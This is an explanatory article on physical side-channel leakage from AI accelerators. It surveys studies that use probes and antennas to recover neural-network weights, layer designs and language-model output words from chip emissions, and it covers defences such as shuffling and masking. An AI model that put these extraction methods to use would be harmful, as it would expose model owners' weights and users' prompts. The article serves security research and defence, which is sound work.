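# Electromagnetic, power and acoustic leakage from AI accelerator racks and training clusters

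## How computing hardware gives away what it does

A running computer radiates weak radio signals, draws electric current and makes some noise, and all three vary with what it is computing. Security researchers call any of these a side channel when it carries information about the computation. A side channel that reveals protected information to someone who receives it is a compromising emanation. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study of these emanations and for the protections against them.

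AI accelerators are processors built for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and companies that train large models run thousands of them. These machines hold a model's weights (the numbers it has learned), its internal design and the text users send it, all of which their owners guard. The published side-channel experiments on accelerators used single boards and consumer graphics cards. A datacentre rack differs in scale, packaging and cooling, but the leakage has the same physical origin.

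### Why switching circuits leak

A processor is made of transistors that act as switches, timed by a clock signal. In CMOS, the circuit technology of nearly all digital chips, it takes current to charge a wire from 0 to 1 but very little to hold a value. So even a chip with no fault or design error draws current in pulses, one per clock tick, and the changing current creates a changing magnetic field around the conductor.

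The size of each pulse depends partly on the operation, since a multiplication activates different blocks of the chip than a memory read does. It also depends on how many bits of the data change value. *Improving Efficiency in Neural Network Accelerator Using Operands Hamming Distance optimization* (2020) gives an example. If an accelerator's input wires receive the two-bit weights 00, 11, 00, 11 in that order, each step flips both bits, for a total of six flips. If the same weights arrive as 00, 00, 11, 11, only two bits flip. In the paper's test with the weights of a small image-recognition network, the number of flips correlated strongly with the energy used.

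The data being processed can noticeably change the total power draw of a datacentre card. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement on the A100, an NVIDIA datacentre GPU, in which the same matrix multiplication drew 67% more average power with random values than with fixed ones, and another study that found changes near 40%. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) gives bit flips as the likely cause. The GPU has 3,456 double-precision arithmetic units with 192 input bits each, so some 660,000 bits can flip from one cycle to the next. Random against constant data is about the widest contrast possible, and the difference between two sets of real weights would be much smaller. These figures also don't establish whether an outsider could detect the difference.

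### Carriers

Slow changes in current radiate poorly because their wavelengths are far longer than the conductors in a computer. A signal that varies a thousand times a second has a wavelength of 300 kilometres, while the conductors are centimetres long. *Injected and Leaked* (2026) describes leakage in general with a transfer function, which acts as a filter between the internal voltage and the voltage the listener receives. The filter combines how well the hardware happens to work as an antenna with the effects of whatever the signal meets on its way. It weakens the signals from most of what a processor does.

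Carriers get around this. A carrier is a steady oscillation, like the wave an AM radio station transmits. A workload that makes the carrier stronger and weaker imprints its own pattern on it, which is called amplitude modulation. Computers produce many carriers by accident. *FASE* (Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic, 2015) finds them by running a program that alternates between two activities at a known rate, then searching the radio spectrum for oscillations whose strength alternates at the same rate. The strongest carriers it found came from three parts of the machine.

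- Voltage regulators, which convert the supply to the low voltage a chip needs, switch on and off at roughly 200 to 500 kHz. The heavier the load, the stronger the emission. Processor and memory often have separate regulators at different frequencies, so a listener can tell their power draws apart.
- Memory refresh, the periodic rewriting that keeps memory chips from forgetting, gives a signal whose strength depends on how often programs access the memory.
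- Memory clocks radiate more strongly when the memory is busy.

Because these oscillations have sharp edges, each also appears at multiples of its own frequency (harmonics).

On a spectrum, modulation appears as a pair of sidebands, one on each side of the carrier. If a program repeats a loop every microsecond, peaks appear 1 MHz above and below the carrier, then at 2 MHz, and so on. *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues from simulations that the sideband pattern is the frequency content of the processor's power consumption, shifted up to the carrier. An idle core leaves a clean spectrum. Strict repetition produces sharp peaks, slightly irregular repetition smears them into bumps, and irregular work produces one broad lobe that is much harder to interpret.

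The two studies disagree on whether a processor's activity modulates its clock signal. Bae and colleagues found that it did when they placed small coils over the chip of a Raspberry Pi. Callan and colleagues tested desktop-era systems and found only weak signals at the processor clock frequencies, which did not respond to activity. The difference is probably due to distance from the chip and to spread-spectrum clocking, which varies a clock's frequency slightly so that its emissions spread over a wider band. Manufacturers use this technique to meet interference rules, so any added secrecy is a side effect.

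GPUs have the same kinds of carrier. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the received signal as the carrier multiplied by a workload term, which is mostly a series of steps as the network's layers read and write memory. Spread-spectrum clocking did not hide the signal on the consumer cards tested. It is less clear what the memory carrier looks like on a datacentre GPU, where the memory sits in the same package as the processor. The connections there are far shorter than the traces on a consumer card's circuit board, and shorter conductors generally make poorer antennas.

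### Supply cables and sound

Variations in the current that a chip draws also travel back along the supply, through the regulator, the card's power cable, the rack's power supplies and eventually the building's feed. Capacitors at every stage store charge and smooth out fast changes, so, as Callan and colleagues note, power measurements work best close to the processor. At the building's feed, variations within a clock cycle are gone, but swings that last milliseconds or seconds can remain.

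The same currents also produce sound. A varying current pulls on the windings of a coil, a varying voltage makes the ceramic in many capacitors swell and shrink, and either can make the circuit board vibrate and emit sound. In *TEMPEST@Home*, Davidov and Oldenburg list capacitor whine and relay clicks among the everyday signs of a machine's internal state. A regulator switches at a frequency far above human hearing, so an audible whine tracks slower swings in the load. Fans respond even more slowly, speeding up once the chip has warmed, usually seconds after the work began.

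### Cards, racks and clusters

The accelerator cards in most experiments were circuit boards with one GPU, its memory, a dozen or so voltage regulators and a fan. The current datacentre equivalent is considerably bigger. NVIDIA says its Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors on two dies and 224 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do the computing in parallel. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) probed a small Jetson board with eight working multiprocessors.

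A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors in 18 trays. Each tray has two modules, and each module has two GPUs and one processor. Fast links let the rack work as one machine. It contains 1,296 NVIDIA and memory chips, according to NVIDIA's product page. The rack is rated at 227 kW at its highest power setting, which NVIDIA's documentation describes as a planning figure, not a forecast of actual draw. Lenovo lists its version of the previous generation, the GB300 NVL72, at 118 kW of liquid-cooled and 18 kW of air-cooled power. A more conventional rack of four DGX B300 servers, each with eight GPUs, uses about 56 kW, according to NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*.

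| Rack | GPUs | Power | Power per GPU, whole rack counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four DGX B300 servers | 32 | about 56 kW | 1.8 kW |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 136 kW | 1.9 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | up to 227 kW | 3.2 kW |

The cooling system determines what can be heard and how close a probe can get. According to Lenovo, liquid cools the GPUs, processors and switches in the GB300 rack, while fans still move air over the optical modules, drives and power boards. NVIDIA's Rubin trays have no fans and take in water at 45 °C, but pumps, heat exchangers and some air cooling in the hall remain. The liquid-cooling plate on each GPU covers the spot where an experimenter would want to put a coil.

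A training cluster consists of many such racks on one network. NVIDIA's standard building block is eight racks, or 576 GPUs, and the company puts about 40,000 GPUs (about 555 racks) in a 100-megawatt site.

The signal depends on what such a cluster is doing. In each training step, it runs a batch of examples through the model, works out how each weight should change to reduce the error, combines those changes across all the GPUs, and updates the weights. Tao and colleagues' software, which they ran on up to 512 GPUs, combines the changes once per step. Thousands of GPUs therefore compute and wait together, and the site's power draw rises and falls with them, by megawatts according to NVIDIA. In inference, when a finished model answers users, the weights stay fixed and demand comes in irregular bursts. A listener who wants the weights needs many recordings made while the weights stay the same.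 A deployed model may provide months of such recordings, but during training the weights change at every step, though usually only slightly.

### What leaks, and to whom

Leakage can reveal three kinds of information, which differ greatly in value. Workload leakage shows what kind of job is running, when, and how large it is. The synchronised power swings, for example, distinguish a training run from a chat service without exposing anything inside the model. Architecture leakage shows a model's layers and their sizes, which Xiao and colleagues reconstructed using an antenna metres away. Data leakage exposes the actual weights, prompts, output tokens or cryptographic keys. Horvath and colleagues recovered weights with a probe held against a chip.

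The kinds of leakage also differ in how fast the listener must measure. A few readings per second can be enough to follow a training run, whereas Xiao and colleagues sampled 8 million times a second in their feasibility test and Horvath and colleagues sampled 20 billion times a second. Distance and filtering destroy fast detail more easily than slow detail. This is the main physical reason to expect workload leakage to travel furthest, though it doesn't guarantee that data leakage stays near the hardware.

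A listener can be in one of four places. The first is on the chip, with a coil within millimetres of the silicon. This takes physical access to an opened machine, and was easy on the Jetson board because its silicon is exposed. The second is in the room, with an antenna some metres from the rack, perhaps in a technician's bag or in equipment left behind. The third is beyond the wall, which could be in a corridor or, in a shared datacentre, the neighbouring tenant's space. The fourth is on the power feed, with a meter anywhere from the card's cable to the grid connection. This method doesn't use radio signals, so walls don't hinder it, but every capacitor along the way does. The Rubin rack has about six times the energy buffering of its predecessor, added for the grid's benefit, which should also make listening from the building side harder.

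### Decibels, noise and distance

Engineers compare signal powers in decibels (dB) because the ratios can be very large. Ten decibels is a factor of 10, 20 dB is 100, 60 dB is a million, and 3 dB is close to 2. Shielding effectiveness, which is how much an enclosure weakens a field at a given frequency, is also measured in decibels, so a millionth of the power remains behind 60 dB of shielding. Absolute power is often given in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt. Ordinary laboratory receivers can work with very weak signals. One spectrum in Callan and colleagues' paper is plotted on a scale from −150 to −125 dBm, and the bottom of that scale is a billionth of a billionth of a watt.

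Noise limits what a listener can recover from these signals. It comes from radio stations, other electronics, the receiver's own circuits, and the parts of the chip that are busy with something else. The signal-to-noise ratio is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of everything else in the same band. If the same computation runs a hundred times and the recordings line up exactly, averaging them leaves the signal unchanged and cuts the noise power by a factor of 100, which improves the ratio by 20 dB. A listener can therefore sometimes recover a signal that is weaker than the noise in any single recording.

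Electromagnetic emissions weaken faster with distance close to their source than far from it. In the near field, the magnetic field of a small current loop falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance weakens it by 18 dB. In the far field, where the energy travels away as a wave, doubling the distance weakens it by only 6 dB. Horvath and colleagues use a common formula for the boundary, 2D²/λ, where D is the largest dimension of the source and λ is the wavelength. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 cm, so the far field begins about 8 cm from a 5 cm chip package and 3 metres from a 30 cm card, if the whole card radiates.

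The formula fails for sources much smaller than the wavelength, such as voltage regulators. At 300 kHz the wavelength is a kilometre, and the near field extends to roughly a sixth of that, or 160 metres. Every listener inside the building is therefore in the regulators' near field, where the signal weakens steeply with distance unless a cable or pipe carries it.

### Finding a weight in many traces

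A trace is one recording of a side channel during one run of a computation. A single trace may show when a layer begins and ends, but it will almost never show the value of a weight, because one multiplication contributes a tiny share of a chip's current. Correlation analysis infers such values by collecting many traces and finding the guess that best fits them.

The listener needs to know the inputs, an assumption Horvath and colleagues state explicitly. For each candidate value of the weight, the listener calculates what the chip would have computed with each input and predicts the power from the result. The prediction is usually the Hamming weight, the number of ones in the result, or the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ from the value previously stored in the same location. The listener then calculates the correlation coefficient between the predictions and the measurements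 for each candidate, and the candidate with the highest coefficient is the best guess.

In this example, an unknown weight can only be 3, 5, 7 or 9. The chip multiplies it by each of six known inputs, and the table lists the number of ones in each product and a made-up power reading.

| Input | Measured power | If 3 | If 5 | If 7 | If 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
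| 3 | 58 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 56 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 53 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 11 | 62 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 13 | 52 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| **Correlation** | | −0.37 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

With input 11, for instance, a weight of 5 gives 55, which is 110111 in binary and has five ones; that input also has the highest reading. Over all six inputs, candidate 5 scores highest by a wide margin. Key rank is the position of the true weight when the candidates are ordered by score, counting from 0. If the true weight is 5, the key rank is 0 and the analysis has succeeded. If it is 7, the key rank is 2, since 5 and 9 both scored higher. Researchers can compute the key rank only because they already know the true weight. A real listener doesn't know it and has to judge whether the top candidate stands out from the rest.

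Six traces are enough in this example only because the invented noise is tiny. On a GPU, thousands of other multiplications run at the same moment, so the correlation for the right value may be 0.01 or less. The number of traces needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so a tenth of the correlation takes about a hundred times the traces. The prediction model also can't distinguish some weights, however many traces are collected. Doubling a number in binary only shifts its digits, so a weight of 10 would give the same column as a weight of 5. Horvath and colleagues target the partial sums that build up as the chip adds one product to the next, rather than relying on single products.

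A laboratory often wants to know whether a device leaks at all before anyone tries to recover a value. The leakage test compares two groups of traces, one with the same fixed data every time and one with random data. At each moment in the trace it takes the difference between the group averages and divides it by the uncertainty of that difference:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a group's average, s its standard deviation and n its number of traces. The usual threshold is 4.5 in either direction, which chance alone would exceed about seven times in a million. A trace can easily have a million sample points, so careful laboratories repeat the test and accept only points that exceed the threshold both times.

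A result above 4.5 means that the signal depends on the data, but not that anyone can recover the data from it. The strength of the evidence from a result below 4.5 depends on the number of traces collected. If the two averages differ by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the test needs about 4,000 traces in each group to reach 4.5. If they differ by a hundredth, it needs about 400,000. A report of "no leakage" is hard to use if it omits the detection limit, which is the weakest leak the measurement would have found, because an attacker may collect more traces and detect a weaker leak.

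## Experiments with a probe on the chip

Most of the evidence that neural networks leak their internal values comes from laboratory experiments with a small coil placed within a few millimetres of the processor, where the signal is strongest. Since 2019, researchers have moved from microcontrollers that do one multiplication at a time to the matrix units of a small GPU, and in 2026 one group recovered words from a language model.

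### Microcontrollers and the Edge TPU

In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) studied two microcontrollers, simple processors of the kind found in fitness trackers and smart-home devices. They opened the chip packages, held a probe over the silicon and ran small neural networks on known random inputs. They used signals at the start and end of each computation to align the recordings.

The researchers could tell from the trace which activation function the network applied to each neuron's weighted sum, because the common functions can take very different times to compute. ReLU, which only replaces negative numbers with zero, took about 6 microseconds, while softmax took about 814. Sigmoid and tanh averaged almost the same, at 189 and 185 microseconds, but tanh sometimes took as little as 52, while sigmoid always took at least 152.

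To recover the weights, Batina and colleagues used correlation analysis on one byte of the number at a time, with about 1,000 traces per test. In one test the top candidate was 0.890625 when the true weight was 0.89. They reasonably count this as a success, because a network whose weights are off by less than a thousandth will probably behave much like the original, whereas a cryptographic key with one wrong bit is useless. The attacker recovers the weights one by one, so the effort grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

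Later work targeted commercial accelerators such as the Edge TPU, Google's small, low-power chip for running trained networks inside devices. *TPUXtract* (2024) describes an attack that recovers a network's design from the chip's electromagnetic traces. According to a summary from NC State University, the attack recovers each layer's type, number of nodes, number and size of filters, and activation function, as well as how the filters move over the data. Earlier attacks used a classifier trained in advance on recordings of known networks, and failed on unfamiliar ones. This attack builds its reference recordings as it goes. Its reported accuracy is 99.91%, and *TPUXtract* includes tests on three widely used image-recognition networks, MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50.

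This reveals only the network's architecture. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used a probe on the same chip to recover the network's inputs, which in devices like these can be medical images or measurements of someone's face.

### Weights from a GPU

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) say they were the first to extract a network's weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. They presented their paper, *BarraCUDA*, at USENIX Security in 2025. They attacked two NVIDIA Jetson boards, which are small computers for cameras, drones and robots. The Jetson Nano has one streaming multiprocessor with 128 cores, and the newer Jetson Orin Nano has eight with 1,024 cores in total.

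A GPU is a much harder target than a microcontroller. Its parallel computations add noise to the measurements. Its clock is also unsteady, and the order in which it schedules threads (parallel strands of a program) varies between runs, so the same multiplication appears at a slightly different moment in each trace. The attacker has to align the traces before averaging or correlation will work.

The attack relies on the fact that a GPU can't compute a long sum in one step. The networks were convolutional, meaning that they slide small grids of weights, called kernels, over an image. At each position the GPU multiplies the weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on by the inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and adds each product to a running total:

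s₁ = w₁x₁
s₂ = s₁ + w₂x₂
s₃ = s₂ + w₃x₃

An attacker who knows the inputs and has already found w₁ can calculate s₁, which leaves w₂ as the only unknown in the second line. Correlation analysis then finds w₂, using the Hamming distance between s₁ and s₂ as the prediction. The same procedure then gives w₃. With 16-bit weights limited to the range from −5 to 5, each step has about 35,000 candidates. If the attacker could see only the final total for nine weights, there would be about 35,000⁹ candidates.

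This requires knowing exactly how the software orders its additions, so Horvath and colleagues reverse-engineered the machine code that NVIDIA's inference software produces. They also assume that the attacker already knows the network's architecture and has a practice board of the same type. On the practice board, the attacker can choose the weights and use the leakage test to find where to put the probe and when each weight leaks. About 30,000 traces were enough to locate the first weight.

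The researchers removed the heatsinks from both boards and cooled the chips with a fan. They took their main measurements in the gaps between the power-supply capacitors beside the chip, where the probe was easy to place. On the Orin Nano, this probe detected no GPU signal when held over the chip surface, but a higher-frequency probe did. The leakage therefore reaches at least the components that supply the chip's power. A liquid-cooling plate that covers a datacentre GPU's silicon does not necessarily cover all of these components.

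The target network was EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network, filled with random weights. On the Jetson Nano, with 16-bit weights, the attack took ten days of recording, one or two days of aligning traces and six minutes of computation per weight. Some weights needed far more traces than others, but 20 million was enough for all of those tested. On the Orin Nano, with 8-bit weights, recording and aligning took a day each, and weights needed 300,000 traces on average and 3 million at most. The summary of results lists 9,564 parameters extracted from two layers on the Jetson Nano and 316 from one layer on the Orin Nano. However, one passage describes extracting a single kernel from the first two layers, so it isn't clear how many of the 9,564 the team recovered one by one.

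The 8-bit attack stopped at the first layer because in later layers the attacker has to guess four weights together, a limit that also matters for larger models. The GPU has an instruction that multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds all four products to the total at once. Only one of the four slots held a real weight in this network's first layer, but all four did in later layers. Guessing four weights together gives 2³², or about 4 billion, combinations, which was beyond the team's computing resources.

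An attacker who can choose the inputs can get around this by setting three of every four to zero, so that three of the products are zero and only one unknown weight remains. The team showed that this works on a single-layer network. In a deeper network, the attacker controls only the first layer's inputs, and would have to find images that make earlier layers output zeros in the right places, or record many more traces and keep those where the zeros occur by chance. The paper does not show whether chosen inputs would work on deeper layers in practice.

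NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access to the boards.

### Tensor Cores

BarraCUDA attacked the general-purpose cores of the GPU. Large models do most of their arithmetic on Tensor Cores, separate circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one instruction. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues extended the attack to Tensor Cores, again on a Jetson Orin Nano but at a higher clock speed (920 MHz instead of 625). Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so they photographed the chip's internal layout in infrared and placed the coil near the registers where the Tensor Cores write their results. They targeted a two-layer network with 8-bit weights and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer (32 kernels of nine weights each).

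The main improvement was a better prediction of the signal. NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, which start together and normally stay together. When a warp executes one of these matrix instructions, it multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs, and 16 registers that depend on the weight change at about the same time. BarraCUDA predicted the bit flips for a single thread, which left the changes in the others as noise. Kraken predicts the total:

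P = HD₁ + HD₂ + … + HD₁₆

Here HDᵢ is the Hamming distance between the old and new partial sums for input i. If all 16 registers contribute equally and independently, predicting their sum makes the correlation for the right candidate about √16, or 4, times as high as predicting one of them. The number of traces needed is inversely proportional to the square of the correlation, so the attacker would need about a sixteenth as many.

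The measured improvement over BarraCUDA is uncertain because *Kraken* gives two averages for the new attack. It first gives 300,000 traces per weight, then says in the next sentence that 100,000 are sufficient, "in contrast to millions" for BarraCUDA. The first figure may be BarraCUDA's, included by mistake, since that attack also averaged 300,000 traces for 8-bit weights and took millions in its worst cases. If so, the average fell by a factor of three, despite the target's faster clock and busier hardware. If the new attack did need 300,000, the average didn't fall, though the target was harder.

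The clearest gain came from combining several moments in each trace. As a kernel slides over an image, the GPU reuses the same weight with different inputs, so one trace contains several moments that depend on that weight. The team added the predictions for two or three of these moments, combined the matching samples of the trace, and correlated the two. With three moments, one weight reached key rank 0 after just over 10,000 traces. This result is for a single weight with a well-placed probe, and any one probe position picks up only some of the useful moments.

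All these results depend on chosen inputs. Each register held a sum that involved four weights, and the team set three of the four inputs to zero so that the sum depended on only one weight. They expect an attack on all four weights at once to need more traces.

### Words from a language model

Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, tried to recover the text instead of the weights. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with public weights, on the main processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card. They put a coil against the underside of the circuit board, behind the processor, and didn't have to open the chip.

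A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it converts the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, then multiplies that list by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. In this model the hidden state has 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. The researchers chose this final multiplication because it is long, taking about 22.5 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi, and because the values that go into it determine which token comes next.

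They recorded 120,750 traces while the model repeated one of 50 words, mostly about health, such as "cancer" and "depression". Only the word changed between prompts, and it always came second in the reply. They fixed the processor's clock at 1,500 MHz, and a hardware trigger (an electrical signal sent by the modified software) marked the final multiplication so they could cut every recording at the same point.

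The team converted each trace to a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time, and trained an image-recognition network to tell the words apart. The network identified the word correctly in 97.2% of test traces, compared with 2% for guessing. With only 250 training traces per word, its accuracy was still 89%. Networks given the raw waveforms instead were 5% to 7% accurate, however large the team made them. Researchers who tried only raw waveforms could easily have concluded that the words barely leaked.

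Most of the useful signal lay below 150 MHz, a tenth of the clock frequency, and in the middle of the multiplication.

A classifier trained on 50 words can only output one of those words. To cover other words, Alhalawani and colleagues trained a network to estimate the hidden state from the trace, then multiplied the estimate by the model's public matrix to rank the whole vocabulary. For the 50 words used in training, the right token ranked first in 94.3% of cases. For 25 words not used in training, it ranked in the top 100 of 128,256 tokens in 67% of cases, with a median rank of 54, but never in the top five. For such words, an attacker would probably learn only the topic. In an earlier version of the method, the unseen word "clinic" produced guesses such as "doctor" and "patient".

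The researchers also tried to reconstruct the prompt. They trained a second model on 2.7 million pairs of prompts and hidden states, which they could generate in software because the weights are public. The reconstruction contained the right keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests, and it often paraphrased the instruction correctly ("Write 'hello coping' once, with no extra words"). But every submitted prompt told the model to say "hello" and the keyword, so the keyword was also the word that the model was about to produce. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a trace would reveal an ordinary user's question.

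The fixed clock and the trigger also made the task easier. The test traces came from the same collection as the training traces, whereas a real attacker would train on one device and record another on a different day. The team proposes collecting training traces over several sessions and aligning recordings by the recognisable block that each token leaves in the trace. The attack would also be harder if a company kept its weights secret, because the attacker would have neither the matrix for ranking the vocabulary nor a way to generate the training pairs.

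### From an exposed board to a datacentre card

| Work | Target | Recovered | Traces | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *CSI NN* | Two microcontrollers | Weights, activation functions, layer structure | About 1,000 per test of a weight | Opened package, known inputs |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | 16-bit weights in two layers | Up to 20 million | Heatsink removed, known inputs |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | 8-bit weights in one layer | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | Heatsink removed, known or chosen inputs |
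| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano, Tensor Cores | 288 8-bit weights | 100,000 or 300,000 on average | Exposed silicon, chosen inputs |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | Output words | 2,415 per word for training and testing | Fixed clock, trigger, public weights |

These experiments leave little doubt that the values a chip processes affect the field around it, strongly enough to identify individual weights and words. They don't show how many traces an attacker would need for a datacentre GPU, or whether any number would be enough, because the networks were small and each board was the only one of interest on the bench.

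The most obvious difference is the amount of work done in parallel. The layer that Kraken attacked ran 512 threads on four streaming multiprocessors, and a Rubin GPU has 224 multiprocessors. For large GPUs, Horvath and colleagues suggest locating every multiprocessor and covering them with several probes at once, at a cost that rises with the number of multiprocessors. However, they found that more work doesn't always add much noise. When BarraCUDA's target processed 16 images at a time instead of one, the number of threads rose from 512 to 7,232, but 500,000 traces were still enough for the attack. They attribute this to the small GPU's limit on how many threads it can run at once, which leaves the rest waiting. A datacentre GPU would run many more threads at once, so this result may not carry over.

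Cooling is a practical barrier too. A Jetson board keeps working with its heatsink removed if a fan cools it. A GPU that accounts for 1.8 kW or more of its rack's power would not last long without its cold plate, so the attacker would have to fit a probe around the plate or tamper with it. The other 71 GPUs in a Rubin rack would also be radiating at similar frequencies.

The attacker may also lack knowledge that these experiments assumed. A customer of a chat service knows their own prompts, but not the other customers' text that the server processes alongside them. An attacker with enough money can buy a GPU of the same model to practice on, but the AI company's inference software is harder to get. Without it, the attacker doesn't know the order in which the GPU adds up the products it computes.

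Both GPU papers recommend shuffling and masking as defenses. In shuffling, the software varies the order of multiplications from run to run so that an attacker can't predict it. Masking combines each value with random numbers so that the signal no longer follows the real data. Both defenses slow the computation.

### Whether anyone could recover a whole model

Adnan Siraj Rakin, who studies these attacks at Binghamton University, thinks that obtaining an exact copy of a large network this way is practically impossible. In *Spilling the Neural Tea*, an April 2026 post on the blog of SIGARCH, the Association for Computing Machinery's computer-architecture group, he writes that no existing side channel can predictably recover billions of weights. He gives no calculation and relies on the gap between what researchers have demonstrated and what a language model contains.

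If BarraCUDA's published figure of six minutes per weight is the time on one machine, extracting a million weights would take about 11 years and a billion about 11,000 years. The work divides easily, so 10,000 machines would finish the billion in a little over a year. Horvath and colleagues say that they lacked the means to extract all of EfficientNet, which has millions of weights, but that a well-funded company or a state would have them. The amount of computing therefore doesn't by itself rule out extracting a large model, provided that each weight is as easy to extract as those in the experiment.

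Each weight of a language model is much harder to recover. When the researchers ran Llama 3.2 1B on a consumer GPU, each register held the sum of eight products, so a direct attack would have to guess eight 16-bit weights together. *Kraken* proposes keeping seven of the eight inputs fixed, so that their combined contribution is a single unknown 32-bit constant. The attacker guesses this constant together with the eighth weight, which has about 5,100 plausible values. That gives about 2⁴⁴ (18 trillion) combinations per weight, which the researchers consider practical for an attacker with adequate computing resources. This is about 4,000 times the 2³² combinations that were out of reach for BarraCUDA.

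Keeping the inputs fixed is also a problem, because a language model converts each token to a preset list of numbers, called an embedding, before the first layer. The attacker can choose the token but can't set individual numbers in the list to zero or hold seven of them constant while varying the eighth. Horvath and colleagues therefore say their chosen-input attacks won't work on language models. The attacker would have to target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, and the team hasn't yet worked out how the hardware adds up the products. I give this problem more weight than the number of parameters, because using more machines doesn't solve it.

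Rakin advises attackers and defenders to think about functional equivalence, meaning a copy that gives the same answers on the inputs that matter to the attacker. Coarse facts about the weights, such as which are zero, whether they are positive or negative, and how many bits each one has, could help to train such a copy. An attacker may know some facts of this kind without measuring them. Software that shrinks weights to short integers commonly scales each block by its largest value, so, as Horvath and colleagues point out, an attacker who knows the block size already knows that one weight in every block is at the end of the range. But training a copy also takes data, and Rakin concedes that an attacker may not have any of the original training set.

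Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) describe the threat in stronger terms in *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks that extract neural networks, writing that it could severely jeopardise the networks' confidentiality. This is compatible with Rakin's position, because a company that sells cameras containing a small network has good reason to worry about a thief who buys a camera and takes it apart, even if a billion-parameter model is safe from the same method.

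The other reply to Rakin is that a thief may not need the whole model. Many companies adapt a public model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a pair of narrow matrices whose product is added to them. For a square matrix 2,048 numbers wide, an adapter of width 8 has 32,768 weights, against 4.2 million in the matrix itself. At six minutes per weight, 50 machines would recover the adapter in under three days. But an adapter inside a language model has the same problem with inputs as the rest of the model, so although there are fewer weights to recover, each one is no easier to recover.

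Prompts and replies are smaller still, often a few hundred tokens, and an attacker who wants them doesn't need to know the inputs. But a model produces each token of a conversation only once, so the attacker can't record it repeatedly, as with a weight. After its training phase, the Raspberry Pi attack worked from a single trace per token. That trace contained only one user's token, whereas a server usually computes the next token for many users in one batch.

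## Experiments with an antenna metres away

Unlike a probe on the chip, an antenna across the room doesn't require the listener to open the machine, remove its cooling or touch the board. But the signal is far weaker and is mixed with other emissions in the room. Since 2022, researchers have used such antennas to recover the layers of neural networks running on consumer graphics cards, and one group has also found faint evidence of individual weights.

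### Recognising layers by eye

Liang, Zhan and colleagues say in *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022) that they were the first to extract a network's design from a modern GPU at a distance. They ran image-recognition networks on an RTX 2080, a consumer card, and recorded its emissions with a software-defined radio, a receiver that leaves most of the signal processing to a computer. They tuned the radio to an emission from the card's memory clock, which on NVIDIA cards appears at an eighth of the memory's transfer rate. When a network starts running, the RTX 2080 switches to a performance level with a transfer rate of 13,600 MHz, and a signal appears at 1,700 MHz. That part of the spectrum is almost empty when the card is idle, so a listener can tell when the card is working just by detecting the signal.

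Spread-spectrum clocking spreads this carrier over several megahertz, so a filter wide enough to keep the whole signal also lets in noise. But the clock frequency varies in a fixed, repeating pattern. A listener can record that pattern from another card of the same model, align it with the recording from the target and cancel the variation. This concentrated most of the energy in a band 0.4 MHz wide, and an ordinary filter then removed much of the noise.

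With the antenna 2 metres away, the researchers identified the layers of two well-known networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, largely by looking at the traces. The trace of a convolutional layer starts with a burst of spikes as the card moves data, then swells into an arch and ends with a gap. A dense layer, in which every input connects to every output, produces an even band. Short layers leave almost no mark, but some can be detected indirectly. For example, a pooling layer shrinks the data, so the next convolution takes about half as long. A 16 cm drywall partition weakened the signal, but the layers were still recognisable after processing.

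The length of each segment also reveals the layer's settings. For one input size, a layer of 3 × 3 kernels lasted about 14,200 samples with 32 kernels, 27,500 with 64 and 52,800 with 128, so doubling the number of kernels roughly doubled the time. Designers mostly choose from a handful of kernel sizes and counts, so the listener has only a short list of settings to compare. When two settings take nearly the same time, the listener needs several recordings to decide which is more likely.

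Timing also depends on the software. With a smaller input, a layer whose 64 kernels moved two pixels at a time took more than twice as long as one whose kernels moved a single pixel, although it required only about a quarter of the arithmetic. The software probably used a less efficient method for it. A listener could learn of this slowdown only by timing the same software on a similar card.

Liang and colleagues call their results preliminary and give no accuracy score. Their evidence is a set of labelled traces from networks they chose themselves, and interpreting a trace from a known network is easier than identifying an unknown network from its trace. They couldn't recover weights, and with very small inputs (images 28 × 28 pixels) they could no longer distinguish the layers. Still, the traces are strong evidence that the radiation 2 metres from the card carried information about a network's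 structure.

### Reconstructing unfamiliar networks

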